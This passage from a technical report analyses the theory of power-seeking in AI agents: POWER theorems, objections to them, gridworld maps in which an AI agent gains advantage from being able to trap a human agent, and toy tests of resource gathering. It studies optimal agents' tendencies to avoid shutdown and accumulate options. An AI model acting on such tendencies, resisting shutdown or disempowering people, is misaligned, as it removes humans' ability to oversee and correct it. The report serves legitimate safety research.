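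In an example constructed for this report, an agent at a fork can go left, directly to one permanent state, or right, into a corridor for one step and then to its choice of three permanent states. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Let x be the reward of the state on the left, c the reward of the corridor, and M the largest of the three rewards beyond it. After multiplying both values by 1−γ, and leaving out the discount for the first move, which is the same on both sides, left is worth x and right is worth

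$$(1-\gamma)c+\gamma M$$

Right is better when this exceeds x. Since x is uniform, the probability that x falls below any number between 0 and 1 is that number itself. The share of reward functions for which right is best is therefore the average of the expression above. The average of c is 1/2 and the average of M is 3/4, so the share is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{3\gamma}{4}=0.5+0.25\gamma$$

An agent that counts the next n steps equally, and ignores everything after them, gets nx on the left and c + (n−1)M on the right. Dividing by n and averaging in the same way gives

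$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{2}+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{3}{4}=0.75-\frac{0.25}{n}$$

The two formulas agree when n equals the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 or a lookahead of ten steps, going right is best for 72.5 per cent of reward functions. An agent that looks only one step ahead is equally likely to go left or right, and even an agent with an unlimited horizon goes left for a quarter of reward functions.

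At every value of γ, the corridor's POWER is 3/4 and the left state's is 1/2, so farsightedness doesn't make going right more powerful. It increases the share of agents that go right, because more farsighted agents give less weight to the corridor's own reward and more to the rewards beyond it.

The horizon matters more when the corridor is longer. If the corridor takes k steps, going right is best for a share $0.5+0.25\gamma^k$ of reward functions with discount factor γ, or $0.75-0.25k/n$ for an agent that looks n steps ahead, where n is at least k. With a ten-step corridor, the share is about 59 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 73 per cent at γ = 0.99, and an agent that looks ten or fewer steps ahead has no tendency to go right.

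So far the corridor states have had the same average reward as any other state. Getting a resource usually means giving something up, so suppose that every step in the corridor has a reward of zero. The share of agents that go right then becomes $0.75\gamma^k$, or $0.75(1-k/n)$ for a fixed lookahead. Whether most agents go right, towards the extra options, now depends on the planning horizon. With a fixed lookahead, they do so only if n is more than three times the length of the corridor. For a corridor of ten steps, a majority requires a lookahead of more than 30 steps, or a discount factor above 0.96.

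The theorem that holds for every γ doesn't cover this fork, even with random rewards in the corridor, because the agent reaches a permanent state in one step on the left and in two on the right. Its conclusion can also fail. If we assign the rewards 0, 0.9, 0.99, 1, 1 and 1 at random to the six states, including the start, and set γ to 0.5, left is strictly better in 45 per cent of the arrangements, right is strictly better in 40 per cent, and the rest are ties. Thorstad applies the every-γ theorem to a shutdown state that the agent enters directly, but this comparison needs the theorem for γ = 1.

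### POWER at the two extremes

As γ approaches 0, only the next reward counts. If the agent's actions have deterministic results and the rewards are independent and identically distributed, it follows from the definition that the states with the most POWER are those with the most immediate successors. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with five successors has a POWER of 5/6, while a state with two has a POWER of 2/3, even if those two lead to a thousand other states.

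At γ = 1, a finite delay doesn't reduce the value the agent can obtain, so it can do at least as well from its present state as from any state it could move to. Moving therefore can't increase its POWER, and if the agent can stay without losing any options, staying keeps its POWER as high as any move could.

Acquiring a resource therefore increases POWER at γ = 1 only relative to an action that might lose it. Suppose the agent can reach one permanent state without a key and three with it. As long as the key is certain to remain available, the agent's POWER is 3/4 whether or not it has picked up the key. If the key has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing for good while the agent waits one step, waiting gives an expected POWER of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.725, whereas taking the key now keeps POWER at 0.75.

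Turner and colleagues prove a related bound for values of γ below 1. Suppose rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can move with certainty from state s to state s′ in one step, and back again. Then

$$\left|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\right|\le(c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

An agent at s can always move to s′ and then act as it would have if it had started there. The move takes one step, which has a weight of only 1−γ in the average, and in that step the agent can lose at most the difference between the best and worst rewards. The same holds for moving from s′ to s.

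With rewards between 0 and 1, two such states can differ in POWER by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The bound adds up over steps, so states ten reversible steps apart differ by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99, and the difference approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

A key that the agent can pick up and put down at will is a reversible resource. The further ahead an agent looks, the less POWER it gains by picking up such a key now instead of later.

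### From keeping options to gathering resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for this. Their results support a tendency to avoid shutdown, but an agent might avoid shutdown without gathering many resources. He adds that taking everything could leave an agent with fewer options. Gallow, for example, argues that an agent that disempowered humanity might have fewer agents to interact with.

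Including the resource in the state can close part of the gap. If a key opens permanent states that are otherwise out of reach, and the agent must either take it now or lose it forever, the theorem for γ = 1 can apply directly. But a proof about one key does not show that agents accumulate as much as they can. With uniform rewards, going from one permanent state to two raises POWER by 0.167, but going from ten to eleven raises it by less than 0.008. An agent that had to give up 0.06 of its average reward for each additional permanent state, before learning its goal, would stop at three.

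An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for more reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example at γ = 1 in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the other two thirds.

One agent's power may not come at another's expense. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever any of them suggested. Each can bring about any order, and none has less power because the others have it too. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER will disempower others.

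Thorstad also questions the method of counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make agents harmless by telling them about it. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as more or less the same, counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

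This objection is strong, but it doesn't defeat every version of the argument. In the fork at γ = 1, replacing the state on the left with a choice of four cuts the share that goes right from 3/4 to 3/7, but only if the four new states have independent rewards. If they always have the same reward, the share remains 3/4. The argument therefore has to count only differences that agents might care about. A key is more likely to add such differences than a new way of counting sheep, because it can lead to outcomes that differ in many respects, but someone has to make that case for each environment.

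Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these outcomes would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more shuffled versions of him that prefer a crime. None of this makes him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a random draw. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad forms of power-seeking. Their theorem can't be used to settle how hard it is, because it doesn't cover how agents acquire their goals.

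### Biases and their limits

Gallow also starts from random desires, but he lets an agent care about how it gets somewhere as well as where it ends up. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might dislike stopping to gather resources, and one that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by gathering them.

In one-off choices, his bias towards leaving less to chance appears only when there are at least three actions, because random desires are equally likely to favour either of two. An action with many possible results has an expected value close to the average, so it is less likely to be the best option. In one of his illustrations, three actions that differ only in their number of possible results have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being best. These biases are small enough that an observer who relied on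 them would often predict an agent's choice wrongly.

The bias he describes towards actions that allow more choices later can be much larger. In the fork at γ = 1, the agent has four plans, one for each permanent state. Three of them begin by going right, so if each plan is equally likely to be best, the agent goes right with a probability of 75 per cent. If each plan on the right instead leads to an even gamble between two outcomes of its own, and the agent's desires for all the outcomes are independent and normally distributed, going right leaves more to chance and its probability falls to about 70 per cent. It stays above one half however much the plans on the right leave to chance, so in this example the effect of having more choices outweighs the effect of having less certainty.

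Tarsney's framework of lotteries includes an argument closely related to the symmetry argument. He counts one situation as at least as powerful as another if swapping some outcomes turns every lottery available in the second into one available in the first. An agent with random goals is then at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation, but not necessarily more likely. For example, suppose one option gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another lets the agent choose between lotteries with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second option offers more choice, but an agent takes the first if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A. With random goals, these two preferences are equally likely.

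To get a strict tendency, Tarsney requires the more powerful situation to contain the exchanged lotteries with room to spare in every direction. Many real options don't meet this condition, and then nothing follows about which one an agent will choose. He thinks predictions are most informative when agents have a good chance of nearly absolute power, which is far from a small gain that leaves many obstacles and rivals in place.

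### Optimal agents and trained agents

The theorems about POWER concern optimal policies, which agents trained on difficult tasks rarely have. An agent may also have options it doesn't know about. Turner and colleagues give an example with five permanent states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomical number. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. They therefore define a version of POWER relative to the policies an agent would actually follow. The same definition could describe an agent with a short lookahead, for which distant states would add no POWER until the agent was close enough to plan a route to them.

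In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement of the setting always changes a choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If n different rearrangements do this, and never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

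In a simplified Pac-Man with three endings, the player either dies at once or survives to eat a cherry or an apple. For each reward function that makes death best, swapping death's reward with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's instead makes the apple best. Survival is therefore best for at least twice as many reward functions as death is. In the fork at γ = 1, the same reasoning gives a ratio of at least three to one, which matches the 75 per cent calculated above.

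Retargetability requires very little foresight. A procedure that picks one of the three endings at random, ignoring its reward function, also survives two times in three and counts as retargetable. So seeing many agents end up with more options isn't enough to conclude that they planned for it. A procedure that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player collects keys, swords and other items in a temple full of traps. They imagine an agent rewarded only for what is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions favour leaving. If the run ended before the agent could leave the first room, it could not reach any of the screens outside, and the tendency to leave would disappear.

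Agents that have to learn are similarly limited by how well they can explore. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the game's first room, so changing the items' values couldn't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli compare it with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If this algorithm trains an agent that stays in the first room for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword makes it train one that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable and will therefore produce agents with stronger tendencies to seek power. They base this on a semi-formal analysis of the game and didn't train agents to test it.

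*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) brings both sets of results together and proposes attainable utility preservation as a way to limit power-seeking. This method rewards an agent for its task but penalises it for changing its ability to perform a range of other tasks. An agent trained this way would be penalised for picking up a key that greatly increased what it could do, as well as for breaking one.

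Counting reward functions does not show which goals training is likely to produce. In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that a trained agent has learned some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove, under further simplifying assumptions, that it is likely to avoid shutdown. This result is more relevant to real systems than a count over all reward functions, but it depends on how far the training rewards leave the agent's goal undetermined.

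Suppose training fixes the agent's reward for the left-hand state in the fork at x but leaves its other rewards random. At γ = 1, the agent goes right with probability 1 − x³. This is 87.5 per cent if x is 0.5 but only 27 per cent if x is 0.9, so designers who could reliably make the left-hand state that attractive would get most agents to go left. At γ = 0.5, the probabilities are 75 and 5 per cent. When x is 0.9, the more farsighted agent is therefore about five times as likely to pass up the left-hand state for the three options on the right.

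## Gridworld maps of how the horizon changes the value of positions

The theorems about POWER compare the actions available at a fork. In *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems*, Harris and Suo (2022) of Gladstone AI calculated POWER for every cell of several gridworlds to find which positions in a larger environment have the most. They repeated the calculation at different discount factors, so their maps show how farsightedness changes the value of a position to an agent that could have any of many goals.

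Each cell first receives a random reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Value iteration then finds the best policy for those rewards. It starts with a guess at each cell's value and repeatedly replaces it with the cell's own reward plus γ times the highest value among the cells the agent could occupy next. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so reducing it to 1 per cent of its initial size takes two rounds at γ = 0.1 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Averaging the results over many draws of the rewards gives each cell's POWER, which the maps show in colours from dark blue for the lowest value to yellow for the highest.

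The simplest map is a 3×3 grid in which the agent can move in the four compass directions or stay where it is. The centre has the most POWER and the corners have the least. An agent in the centre has five options and is at most two steps from any cell, while an agent in a corner has three options and may be four steps from the cell it wants.

How much POWER differs between cells depends on γ. When γ is close to 0, an agent with m options has a POWER of about m/(m+1), which is 0.75 for a corner, 0.80 for the middle of an edge and 0.83 for the centre. When γ is close to 1, every cell has a POWER close to 0.9, because the agent can walk to the best of the nine cells and stay there, and the walk hardly matters.

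### From junctions to the centre

The second environment is a maze with 31 open cells in a 7×7 square. At γ = 0.01, POWER depends almost entirely on how many cells the agent can occupy next. The agent has two options at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a typical junction, so POWER is about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 respectively. Junctions with the same number of exits have almost the same POWER wherever they are in the maze.

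At γ = 0.99, a cell's value depends much more on its location in the maze as a whole. Harris and Suo compare two junctions that each offer four options. The agent needs at least ten steps to reach the far corner from the first junction, but no more than seven to reach any cell from the second. The short-sighted agent values the two about equally, while the farsighted agent prefers the second. As γ rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the highest values move from junctions all over the maze to a few cells near its centre.

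They found the same pattern on an irregular 220-cell grid shaped like a robot's face. Local features dominated the map at γ = 0.1, while longer distances dominated at γ = 0.99. They report seeing this pattern at every scale they tried, but call that evidence anecdotal.

The word "concentration" can mislead because Harris and Suo scale the colours within each map, so yellow marks the best cell at that discount factor even if it is only slightly better than the rest. In the maze, every cell's POWER approaches 31/32, or 0.97, as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, each extra step on the way to the best cell loses the agent about half a unit of reward, which is weighted by roughly 0.01. Having a goal ten steps away instead of seven therefore lowers average reward by only about 0.014. By comparison, the gap in POWER between a junction and a dead end at γ = 0.01 was about 0.13.

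Farsighted agents agree about which few cells are best, but they lose less by being elsewhere than shortsighted agents do. This is another example of how differences in POWER vanish between positions an agent can move between freely.

Absolute POWER rises with the planning horizon in these grids, where an agent can stay in any cell it likes. Harris and Suo say that it always rises, because a farsighted agent can consider more options, but the earlier example of an agent that had to come straight back from a neighbouring state is a counterexample.

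The size of the differences also depends on how the rewards are distributed. Suppose one cell in the maze, chosen at random, has a reward of 1 and the others have none. For an agent that looks one step ahead, a junction with four options is worth 4/31 and a dead end 2/31, so the junction is worth twice as much, instead of a fifth more. Harris and Suo note that real-world rewards are sparser than the ones they used and suggest testing other distributions.

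### Two agents in the same maze

If farsighted agents all value the same few cells, they might compete for them. Harris and Suo say their first maps give only a hint of this, since each contains a single agent. They then put two agents in the maze and reported the results in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022).

Agent H represents a human, and Agent A represents a powerful AI system that learns much faster. Agent H first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while Agent A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze Agent H's policies and let Agent A learn its best response to each one. The frozen policies represent a human who learns too slowly to adapt while Agent A is learning. They are no longer the best policies available to Agent H, because it learned them before Agent A had any goals.

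Each agent's POWER is the average reward it can expect from a given pair of positions. Harris and Suo measure how well the agents' instrumental values agree by taking the correlation between the two POWERs across all pairs of positions. A correlation of 1 means that what is good for one agent is good for the other. When the correlation is negative, positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, and Harris and Suo call the agents "instrumentally misaligned".

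On the 3×3 grid, which has 81 pairs of positions, the correlation was 1 for agents with identical rewards and about −0.5 for agents with unrelated rewards. When the agents had the same goals, Agent H did slightly better in a corner with Agent A in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with Agent A in a corner (0.914). When Harris and Suo mixed identical and unrelated rewards, the agents needed identical rewards in about a fifth of the draws for the correlation to rise to zero.

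In the maze, they kept the agents' goals unrelated and varied the discount factor, which both agents shared, and whether the agents could occupy the same cell. The correlations were as follows.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could pass through each other, the maze had 961 pairs of positions. With γ = 0.1, Agent H had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and Agent A was in a dead end. In one cell, Agent H's POWER was 0.680 when Agent A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when Agent A stood at a junction. Agent A also preferred junctions, but Agent H's position made little difference to Agent A.

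Agent A's position matters to Agent H, even though neither can get in the other's way, because Harris and Suo attach each reward to a pair of positions. Whenever Agent A moves, Agent H faces a different set of rewards. Agent H learned its policy while Agent A moved at random, so it could only compare the rewards of its own moves averaged over Agent A's possible moves. The more moves Agent A has, the closer those averages are to one half, and the less Agent H gains by choosing the best. If Agent H has four options and looks one step ahead, its POWER is about 0.67 when Agent A has three options and 0.65 when Agent A has four, which is close to the values in the maze. But Agent A knows where Agent H will go next, so it can pick the best of its own moves.

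This weakens the case that agents with unrelated goals compete by default. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, neither agent's POWER would depend on the other's position. The correlation across all 961 pairs would then be zero at every discount factor. The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore come from the assumption that each agent's reward also depends on the other's position. That assumption isn't absurd, since people often care about what others around them are doing, but it produces competition without any shortage of resources.

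### Blocking the corridor

Forbidding the agents to share a cell makes them compete for space and leaves 930 pairs of positions. For short-sighted agents, the rule made the correlation less negative, because both agents lose options when they stand side by side and so both prefer to keep apart. In the comparison above, the corridor cell was next to Agent H, so Agent A now blocked one of Agent H's moves by standing there. Agent H's POWER with Agent A in the corridor fell to 0.640, slightly below the 0.651 with Agent A at the junction.

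For farsighted agents, the same rule made the correlation more negative. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an agent standing at the mouth can keep the other one inside. At γ = 0.99, Agent A had its highest POWER when Agent H was in the corridor and Agent A was close enough to shut it in. Agent H's POWER was much lower in those positions. In Harris and Suo's detailed example, Agent A is two steps away from being able to shut Agent H in.

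Agent A's advantage comes from being able to block the corridor, whether or not it does. In a reply to a reader, Harris explains that standing at the mouth would leave Agent A with fewer options of its own, and therefore less POWER. This is the closest these experiments come to early acquisition, since the benefit of a position two steps away depends on a blocking move that Agent A may never make.

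Harris and Suo tried different discount factors and noticed that signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. They hadn't expected this, and they didn't publish the maps for the values in between. Part of the abruptness may come from the colours. As γ approaches 1, positions that an agent can easily move between become closer in value, while the difference between being trapped and being free remains. If each map's colours run from its lowest value to its highest, the trap will therefore stand out increasingly, even if its absolute effect grows smoothly.

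The table doesn't support a simple link between farsightedness and competition. Agents with the longer horizon were less misaligned when they could share a cell, but when they couldn't, the correlation was the same at both horizons, though for different reasons. Harris and Suo also changed both agents' discount factors together, so the results don't separate the effect of a farsighted AI from that of a farsighted human. They describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and they published only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran.

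### Positions and possessions

A central cell resembles a general resource because it brings the agent closer to many possible goals. But the agent loses that advantage when it walks away, whereas it can carry a key with it. To map the value of a key, Harris and Suo would have had to include in the state whether the agent was holding it. A maze with 31 cells and one key that the agent can take from a fixed cell would need up to 62 states. The key's value at each cell would be the agent's POWER there with the key minus its POWER there without it.

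Even such a map wouldn't show when an agent fetches the key, because POWER averages over many goals and an agent that acts usually has one. In the maze, an agent that knows its best cell is a dead end next to its starting point will go straight there, however high the centre's POWER is. The central cells are good places for an agent to wait if it will learn its goal later, but Harris and Suo's agents already know their rewards when they choose a policy.

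### Does POWER rise and then fall?

Harris expects an agent that maximises a single goal to go through two phases. It first moves to positions that would help with many goals, and then gives up that flexibility to achieve its own goal. For example, agents that make paperclips, thumbtacks or safety pins might all begin by turning the Earth into computing hardware, and differ only in what they do with it. He proposed testing this in a gridworld by running an agent several times and plotting the POWER of each state it visits, to see whether the value first rises and then falls.

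When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, even an agent stuck forever in one state has a POWER of one half, so a pure maximiser can't end with a POWER of zero, contrary to Harris's suggestion. In the maze, POWER would drop even less, because an agent in a dead end can always walk out.

There is also a limit on how quickly POWER can rise. If an agent can move with certainty from state s to state s′, where the reward averages one half, the reasoning behind the earlier bound on differences in POWER gives

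$$\text{POWER}(s)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\gamma\,\text{POWER}(s')$$

POWER never exceeds 1, so one step can raise it by at most (1−γ)/2. At γ = 0.99, that is 0.005 per step, so a two-step trip to fetch a key could add at most 0.01. POWER can fall much faster, since an agent that steps from the maze into a permanent state loses almost 0.5 in one step. The test would therefore look very different at different discount factors. At γ = 1, the first phase would disappear in any world where moves are deterministic.

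A reader raised the related problem that babies would seem to have more power than adults, because people's lives are finite and every decision closes off others. Harris agreed with the reasoning and suggested an experiment in which the agent enters a permanent death state after a fixed number of turns.

A rise and then a fall in POWER wouldn't be enough to show that an agent was acquiring resources. For example, if an agent with γ close to 0 travels from one dead end to another through a single junction, the POWER of the cells along its path is about 0.67, 0.75, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.67, because the only route passes through the junction. An agent wandering at random could produce the same curve. A detour, in which the agent leaves the shortest route to its goal to reach a state with more POWER, would be better evidence. The step at which it left that route would also show when it started acquiring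 resources, which can't be determined from the maps.

Such a test could use POWERplay, the software behind the maps, which Gladstone AI released in October 2022. It estimates POWER in user-designed worlds with one or two agents and includes commands that reproduce every figure in the series. The company hoped that a graduate student with some programming experience could start reproducing its results within an hour and have new ones within a week.

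*Experiments in instrumental convergence*, the index to the series, listed four posts in August 2026, the last of which was the release of POWERplay. By September 2026, no one had reported a result in the discussion where Harris proposed the path test. The series therefore includes neither the path test nor an independent replication of the maps.

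## Tests of resource gathering in toy environments

A direct test of whether the planning horizon determines when an agent starts acquiring a resource would have to meet four conditions. The agent must give something up to get the resource, so that taking it is a real choice. The agent must need the resource only later, and in some runs not at all. The experimenter must vary the lookahead H and hold everything else fixed. The experimenter must also record when the agent sets out for the resource, not just whether it obtains it.

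### What a direct test would look like

A small simulated world is enough to test resource gathering, since the experimenter can work out beforehand what an agent should do there. Suppose fetching a key takes four steps and reduces the agent's reward by 2 when it sets out. At step 40, a door locks with probability 0.4, in which case having the key adds 10 to the reward. Until the agent sets out, there is a 5 per cent chance at each step that the key disappears. The agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and ignores everything beyond its planning horizon.

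The table gives the step at which the agent should set out, according to the timing formulas for a need with a known date. In the second column of results the key is safe, and in the third the risk remains but the probability of needing the key drops to 0.1.

| Lookahead | Key may disappear | Key is safe | Need is unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | never | never | never |
| 4 | 36 | 36 | never |
| 10 | 30 | 36 | never |
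| 20 | 20 | 36 | never |
| 40 | 0 | 36 | never |

Only the first column shows the start time changing with the planning horizon; the other two are controls. If an agent fetches a safe key at step 0, something other than the risk of losing the key is making it start early, and if it fetches a key it will hardly ever need, it may pick up keys out of habit. The key should also lie off the route to the agent's other goals, so that fetching it takes a detour.

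Searches for "prediction horizon", "planning depth" and "lookahead" found no published experiment that meets all four conditions, though one may exist under another name. Sorg and colleagues varied planning depth, but the bird in their experiment had nothing to store. Harris and Suo's maps of POWER show how valuable positions are at different discount factors, but not when an agent collects resources.

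### Batteries and heat stores

The closest experiments come from engineering, where controllers decide when to charge a battery. Such a controller is usually a receding-horizon agent. The stored energy is a resource, and a peak in demand is a need whose timing is known in advance.

*Electric Energy Storage Systems integration in Distribution Grids* (2015) simulates a battery that works alongside a conventional power plant. The battery starts charging as soon as the controller's horizon reaches the start of a rise in demand, and it discharges most strongly when demand is highest. With a longer horizon, it stores energy earlier and cuts the peak by more. Once the horizon is longer than the peak, lengthening it further makes little difference.

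This study varied how far ahead the agent planned and recorded when it began acquiring resources. The start time shifted as the first column of the table suggests. A likely reason is that generating power quickly costs more per unit than generating it slowly. The risk of losing the resource can't be the reason, because nobody was going to take the battery's supply away.

Suppose a plant supplies 10 units an hour, one peak hour requires 22, and the cost of each hour is the square of the plant's output. A controller that sees the peak one hour ahead can generate 16 units in each of the two hours, which costs 512 instead of 584. If it sees the peak three hours ahead, it can generate 13 units in each of four hours, for 676 instead of 784. In general, a lookahead of H hours saves

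$$144\,\frac{H}{H+1}$$

Each extra hour of lookahead makes the agent start an hour earlier, but the total saving never exceeds 144, and 11 hours of lookahead already saves 132. So if hurrying is heavily penalized, an agent can have a reason to start as soon as it sees a need, even when the resource is perfectly safe.

A store can also stay empty because of where each plan ends. In *An optimal home energy management system for modulating heat pumps* (2020), a controller planned 24 hours ahead, carried out the whole plan, and then planned the next 24 hours. Its stores were empty at the end of every plan because leftover energy had no value in the plan. Planning 36 hours ahead but carrying out only the first 24 reduced the problem, and planning 24 hours ahead but replanning every six hours worked almost as well. When the controller planned 96 hours ahead, replanning more often brought no significant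 improvement.

These results suggest that the onset of gathering depends mainly on how far the agent can see beyond the last step it carries out before replanning. This distance was zero hours for the first controller, 12 for the second and 18 for the third. An experimenter who changed the lookahead and the replanning interval together couldn't tell which had moved the onset.

Heat stores that carry energy from summer to winter need much longer planning horizons. *Optimal Operation of a Building with Electricity-Heat Networks and Seasonal Storage* (2024) measures how long. For each day of the year, it solves the planning problem twice, once forcing the stores to end at their minimum level and once at their maximum. If the two solutions differ, it lengthens the horizon by a day and solves both versions again. When the solutions agree, the final storage level no longer affects the decision.

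The horizon this method requires varies from day to day, but 36 days is enough all year. The horizon must be at least long enough for the heat store to charge fully, and the store will charge in summer only if the horizon reaches the coming winter's demand. Variable electricity prices also affect the result. Over the year, the required horizon tends to shrink and then jump up again, as one would expect if the decision depends on a particular future date, which gets closer each day until it passes and a later one replaces it.

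In all three studies, the controller prepares for a demand it forecasts. The studies are good evidence that lookahead affects when an agent starts to stock up for an expected need, but they don't show what an agent does about a need that may never arise.

### Chess with random scores

Chess programs allow a cleaner test of how search depth affects play, though not of when resource gathering starts. Beal and Smith studied programs that scored the positions at the end of their search with random numbers unrelated to who was winning. When copies with different search depths played each other, the deeper-searching ones consistently won.

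The deeper programs tended to choose moves that gave their pieces more mobility, meaning more legal moves in later positions, although nobody had programmed them to value mobility. Beal and Smith attribute the programs' success to a correlation in chess between having many moves available and having a winning one.

The preference for mobility comes from taking the highest of several random scores. Suppose one move will leave the program with four possible next moves and another with two, and the opponent has only one legal reply in either case. If all six final positions get independent random scores, the highest is equally likely to belong to any of them, so the program chooses the first move two times in three. A program that looks only one move ahead gives each move a single random score, so it is equally likely to choose either.

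The opponent's moves have the opposite effect. The program assumes that its opponent picks the reply with the lowest score, and more replies make a very low score more likely. If the search stops after the opponent's reply, the program chooses a move that allows two replies over one that allows four, again two times in three.

In these games, deeper search alone makes a program with an arbitrary goal tend to keep its options open, as the theorems about POWER would suggest. Thorstad's objection to counting states applies too, because random scoring treats almost identical positions as completely different outcomes. The program also can't acquire mobility at one time and use it at another, so these games have no onset of resource acquisition to measure.

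### Discounting at a fixed search depth

Lamont and colleagues held the lookahead fixed within each set of runs and varied how their agent discounted future rewards. At the start, the agent could either take a reward of 4, repeatable at every step, or begin a journey that gave no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Starting the journey means giving up something now for a later benefit, though the journey itself isn't a resource. The agent looked ten steps ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of checking all of them.

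With ordinary discounting, the agent always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less, earning 792 over 200 steps. When γ was 0.6 or more, it always made the journey and earned 33,000. At γ = 0.5, it switched erratically between the two.

With the rewards Lamont and colleagues give, 1,000 received five steps later is worth about 31 at γ = 0.5, while taking 4 at every step forever is worth 8. These values don't support their suggestion that the two policies were so close in value at γ = 0.5 that small errors in the search decided between them. An exact planner would switch to the journey at a γ of about 0.36, so at 0.4 and 0.5 the search missed a better plan that lay within its ten steps.

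Lamont and colleagues also tested hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κn). At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off on the journey. It ignored its previous plan at all 200 steps and never set off. They describe the agent as "eternally procrastinating".

In this example, the agent always intends to prepare and never does, but the cause is unclear. By their formula, setting off immediately at κ = 1.8 is worth 100, while taking 4 first and setting off one step later is worth only about 89, so an exact planner would have left at once. They also report that the agent was farsighted when κ was above 1.8 and myopic when it was below, although a larger κ gives later rewards less weight. Either the settings they report differ from those they used, or the search produced these results.

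They also tested an agent that becomes more farsighted with age, because it weights the reward at step t of its life by $t^{-1.01}$. They cut the lookahead to seven steps and raised the number of samples from 10,000 to 100,000. For about 100 steps, the agent took only the small reward. It then began to alternate between that and the journey, and eventually made the journey every time. An exact planner would not have waited, although the delay looks like the onset that Hutter's ageing agent should show. By the same formula, the journey is worth about 164 at the first step, against about 10 for taking the small reward seven times.

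The experiments show that an agent's choices change as its discounting changes. They can't confirm the level of discounting at which the choices should change, because search errors shifted that point. A direct test would work better in a world small enough for the agent to search exactly.

### A missing planner

*Proximity-Based Non-uniform Abstractions for Approximate Planning* (2014) describes an older planner that failed at almost the same task as the agent in the corridor. The planner represents its surroundings in more detail near the agent than far away. In a problem with three doors and no keys, it found a perfect policy in all ten runs. In two problems where the agent had to pick up a key far from the door it opened, this version of the planner failed every time, which the paper attributes to its inability to plan that far ahead.

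The comparison changed the task but not the planner's method, so it doesn't show how much more foresight would have been enough. Discounting could hide the difference between success and failure altogether. With γ = 0.95, the return was −20 for failure and −19.59 or −18.99 for success. These returns were so close because the route to the goal was long.

A controller for the strategy game StarCraft II failed in a similar way when it had to save money. In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a fast model called JEV to choose one command at a time from a list of those the player could currently carry out. The player needs a second base to expand its economy, and that base costs 400 minerals. The list didn't include the base until the player had 400 minerals, so JEV had to turn down cheaper purchases first to get the option.

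In a 20-minute game against a weak built-in opponent, the controller built up to 68 workers but stayed on one base throughout. Its largest recorded balance was 335 minerals. It chose to wait in 78 per cent of its decisions, so it wasn't buying something at every opportunity, but it had no plan specifying what to wait for.

Ma and colleagues then added a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which set goals about once a minute of game time. When a plan prioritized a second base, their code held back less important purchases until the player had enough minerals for the base. In one game, the first such plan arrived after 1 minute 34 seconds, and the controller ordered the base at 2 minutes 57 seconds, once it had 400 minerals. The combined system won all four of its games against opponents without unfair advantages, including two at the highest difficulty level for such opponents. In each game, a second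 base was under construction or complete within about three minutes.

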